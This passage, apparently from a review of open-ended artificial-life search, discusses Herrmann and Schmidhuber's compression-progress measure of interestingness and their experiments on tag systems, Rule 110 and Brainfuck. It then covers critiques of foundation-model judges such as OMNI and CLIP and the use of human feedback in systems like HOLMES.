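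Some short descriptions take a lot of computing to find or run. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore track the length of the shortest program that produces the data within a given number of steps. As the limit rises, this length can only stay the same or fall, and each fall represents a discovery. If B is a compressed record of everything the system has encountered and o is a new object, then

interest of o = the expected further fall in the shortest description of B and o together.

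Random noise scores nothing because no amount of computing will shorten its description. An object the system already understands also scores nothing, because its description is already as short as possible. The best case is an object that also helps to compress earlier experience, as Newton's law of gravity did by describing both falling objects and the orbits of planets in one short account.

Most earlier measures of learning or compression progress are calculated after the work is done. A search has to choose what to pursue before then, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber look for signs of future progress. They find that the most important sign is how recently the last discovery occurred.

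The reason is a matter of counting. Suppose the shortest known description of some data has k bits, of which m describe its structure and the remaining k − m have no pattern. About 2<sup>k − m</sup> strings fit this account. Now suppose the search has examined every structure that takes fewer than t bits to describe and has found nothing new since m. A string with a further discovery in store must have at least t bits of structure, which leaves fewer than k − t bits without a pattern, so there are at most about 2<sup>k − t</sup> such strings. Dividing one number by the other gives

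chance of another discovery ≈ 2<sup>−(t − m)</sup>.

A gap of 5 bits gives a chance of about 1 in 32, and a gap of 10 gives about 1 in 1,000. These figures show the trend rather than exact odds, because the theorem allows an extra factor that depends on the length of the data. The number and size of earlier discoveries hardly matter, unlike in learning-progress formulas such as OMNI's, which reward the size of a recent gain.

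The calculation assumes that all strings of the same length are equally likely. If random programs produced the data instead, structured strings would be more common and the expected progress would be much greater, by a factor of about 390 with 40 bits still unexplored. Under a third assumption, that slow programs are unlikely, there is almost no expected progress.

The theory converts bits of structure into running time using the busy beaver function, which gives the longest that any program of a given length can run before it stops. This function grows so fast that most of the theory's running times are physically impossible, which seriously limits its practical use. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore tested the idea on three simple systems that can, in principle, carry out any computation.

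| System | How it works | What counted as a program | Programs run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-tag system | Repeatedly deletes the first two letters of a word and adds others at the end | A set of replacement rules with a combined length of up to 13 | About 120 million |
| Rule 110 | Updates a row of on-off cells, each according to itself and its two neighbours | The first 25 or fewer cells of the starting row | About 34 million |
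| Brainfuck | A programming language with very few instructions | Up to 11 instructions | About 2.3 billion |

They ran every program for up to 100,000 steps and looked at outputs that several programs produced in different amounts of time. In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last improvement, the less improvement remained on average. Expected progress was again higher when they assumed that random programs produced the data. The assumption about slow programs led to less pessimistic estimates than in theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

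These tests support the trend at realistic running times, but the researchers could run every short program, whereas nobody can try every short description of a Lenia video. A practical search of artificial life would have to use a neural network or an ordinary compression program instead, and training or running it on each candidate would take much more computation than embedding a few images with CLIP. The experiments also don't show whether a judge that follows this rule would pick better simulations than one that uses CLIP.

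Compression progress is still the only one of these alternatives that excludes noise by definition. But a search that abandons noise may also abandon patterns that merely look like noise. An encrypted message seems random until someone finds the key, and each step without progress makes it look less promising, as it would with noise. Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that such late discoveries happen but argue that they are rare.

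They may be less rare in artificial life than in random strings. Etcheverry and colleagues note that it took 40 years to find a travelling pattern that copies itself in the Game of Life. Enthusiasts made many other discoveries in those years, so a judge that considered the game as a whole would have had reason to persist. Herrmann and Schmidhuber name the Game of Life among the systems where a long history of discoveries should count for more than their theory allows, though they have no formal account of why.

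### The objection to OMNI, and a reply

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI has worked in practice, but they object that its language model in effect predicts what a human would want to learn next. This may not be what a machine would gain most from learning, because humans and machines have different prior knowledge and learn in different ways. A language model also has no special access to what it is about to learn. In domains that people have not explored, Herrmann and Schmidhuber see no clear reason to expect it to distinguish promising directions from unpromising ones.

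This objection is stronger against OMNI than against ASAL. OMNI's judge chooses tasks for an artificial agent, so the agent's progress is what counts. ASAL has no learner, and its results go to researchers, so it makes sense to predict what interests them.

A broader reply draws on Hughes and colleagues, who define open-endedness in terms of an observer's predictions. The observer's choice of loss function determines which prediction errors matter, and so what counts as interesting. In one of their examples, a research student ignores a paper's font and studies its method. If every judgment of open-endedness requires such a choice, a judge free of human bias still has the bias of someone or something else. If the intended observers are people, a judge trained on what people have drawn and written is a natural substitute for them.

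The two positions are more similar than they look, because both papers exclude noise and define interest relative to an observer. Hughes and colleagues also give a version of their definition in terms of compression, which replaces the observer's prediction error with the number of bits the observer needs to record each result. The remaining dispute is over whose compression should count.

Hughes and colleagues raise the possibility that the choice of observer might not matter in the end. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that considers every computable explanation and favours simple ones. If all reasonable observers came to predict roughly as it does, they would eventually agree about which systems are open-ended. But no computer can carry out the method exactly, and the agreement might come long after any actual search had finished.

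The reply also supports CLIP less than it first seems to. Hughes and colleagues argue that a system stays open-ended only as long as its observers keep learning from what it produces. CLIP learns nothing during a search, so at best it can stand in for a person looking at Lenia for the first time, not for a specialist like Chan. A language model that reads an archive of earlier results, as in OMNI-EPIC, is somewhat closer to an observer who learns.

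People also need to be able to learn from results, but the results don't have to resemble what they already know. A biologist could learn a great deal by spending a month studying a simulation unlike anything in the training data, but a judge that predicted the biologist's first impression would probably have discarded the simulation.

### Adding a little human feedback

If the results are for people but the domain is unfamiliar, one compromise is to learn the features from the simulation and let people decide which to pursue. Gangloff found that combining measured features with a model's judgment beat either alone in mathematics. HOLMES was an early attempt at something similar with a human user. After each of its 11 splits, the program can pause for the user to score the groups of patterns, and it then sets more of its goals in the higher-scoring groups. The user gives about six scores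 per pause, or roughly 66 in total. On Picbreeder, by contrast, a user had to choose pictures at every generation.

With this guidance, HOLMES found a wider variety of whichever kind of pattern the user preferred, compact or spreading. However, the experiment used a classifier as the user, and it always chose one kind. Real users would be less consistent and might want something harder to define.

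Two projects from 2023 used human feedback to shape their measures of diversity. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* that measures derived from this feedback outperformed existing unsupervised ones and did about as well as measures designed by hand. They also used the method to make an image generator's output more varied. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that, on a standard set of test problems, features learned from people's answers matched human requirements much better than features learned from the data alone. Neither result is surprising, since human preference was part of the target, but they show that such feedback is usable.

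More recent projects involve people in other ways. Li and colleagues let participants rewrite their prompts as they went, but CLIP still did the scoring. The Flow-Lenia team built a tool that lets researchers browse the archived worlds and choose new measurements for the next search. Cvjetko and colleagues trained a second agent to steer solitons and had people guide the solitons through a maze in real time. The person chose a direction, and the agent worked out where to add or remove matter. This method needs no foundation model, but it is more useful for controlling a known pattern than for deciding which unknown patterns deserve attention.

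None of these newer projects compares human feedback on learned features with a foundation model's judgment. HOLMES would suit such a comparison, because people, CLIP and a model like Gemini could each score the same groups in the user's role. Someone could then check the results against measurements that didn't come from any of them, such as speed, lifespan or self-replication.

Human feedback reintroduces human preferences. If a user scores jellyfish-like forms highest, the search will produce more of them. But the user chooses only the group, and the search varies its members along features learned from the simulation. Some of those features may have no name, and a user who notices an odd variation can pursue it at the next split.
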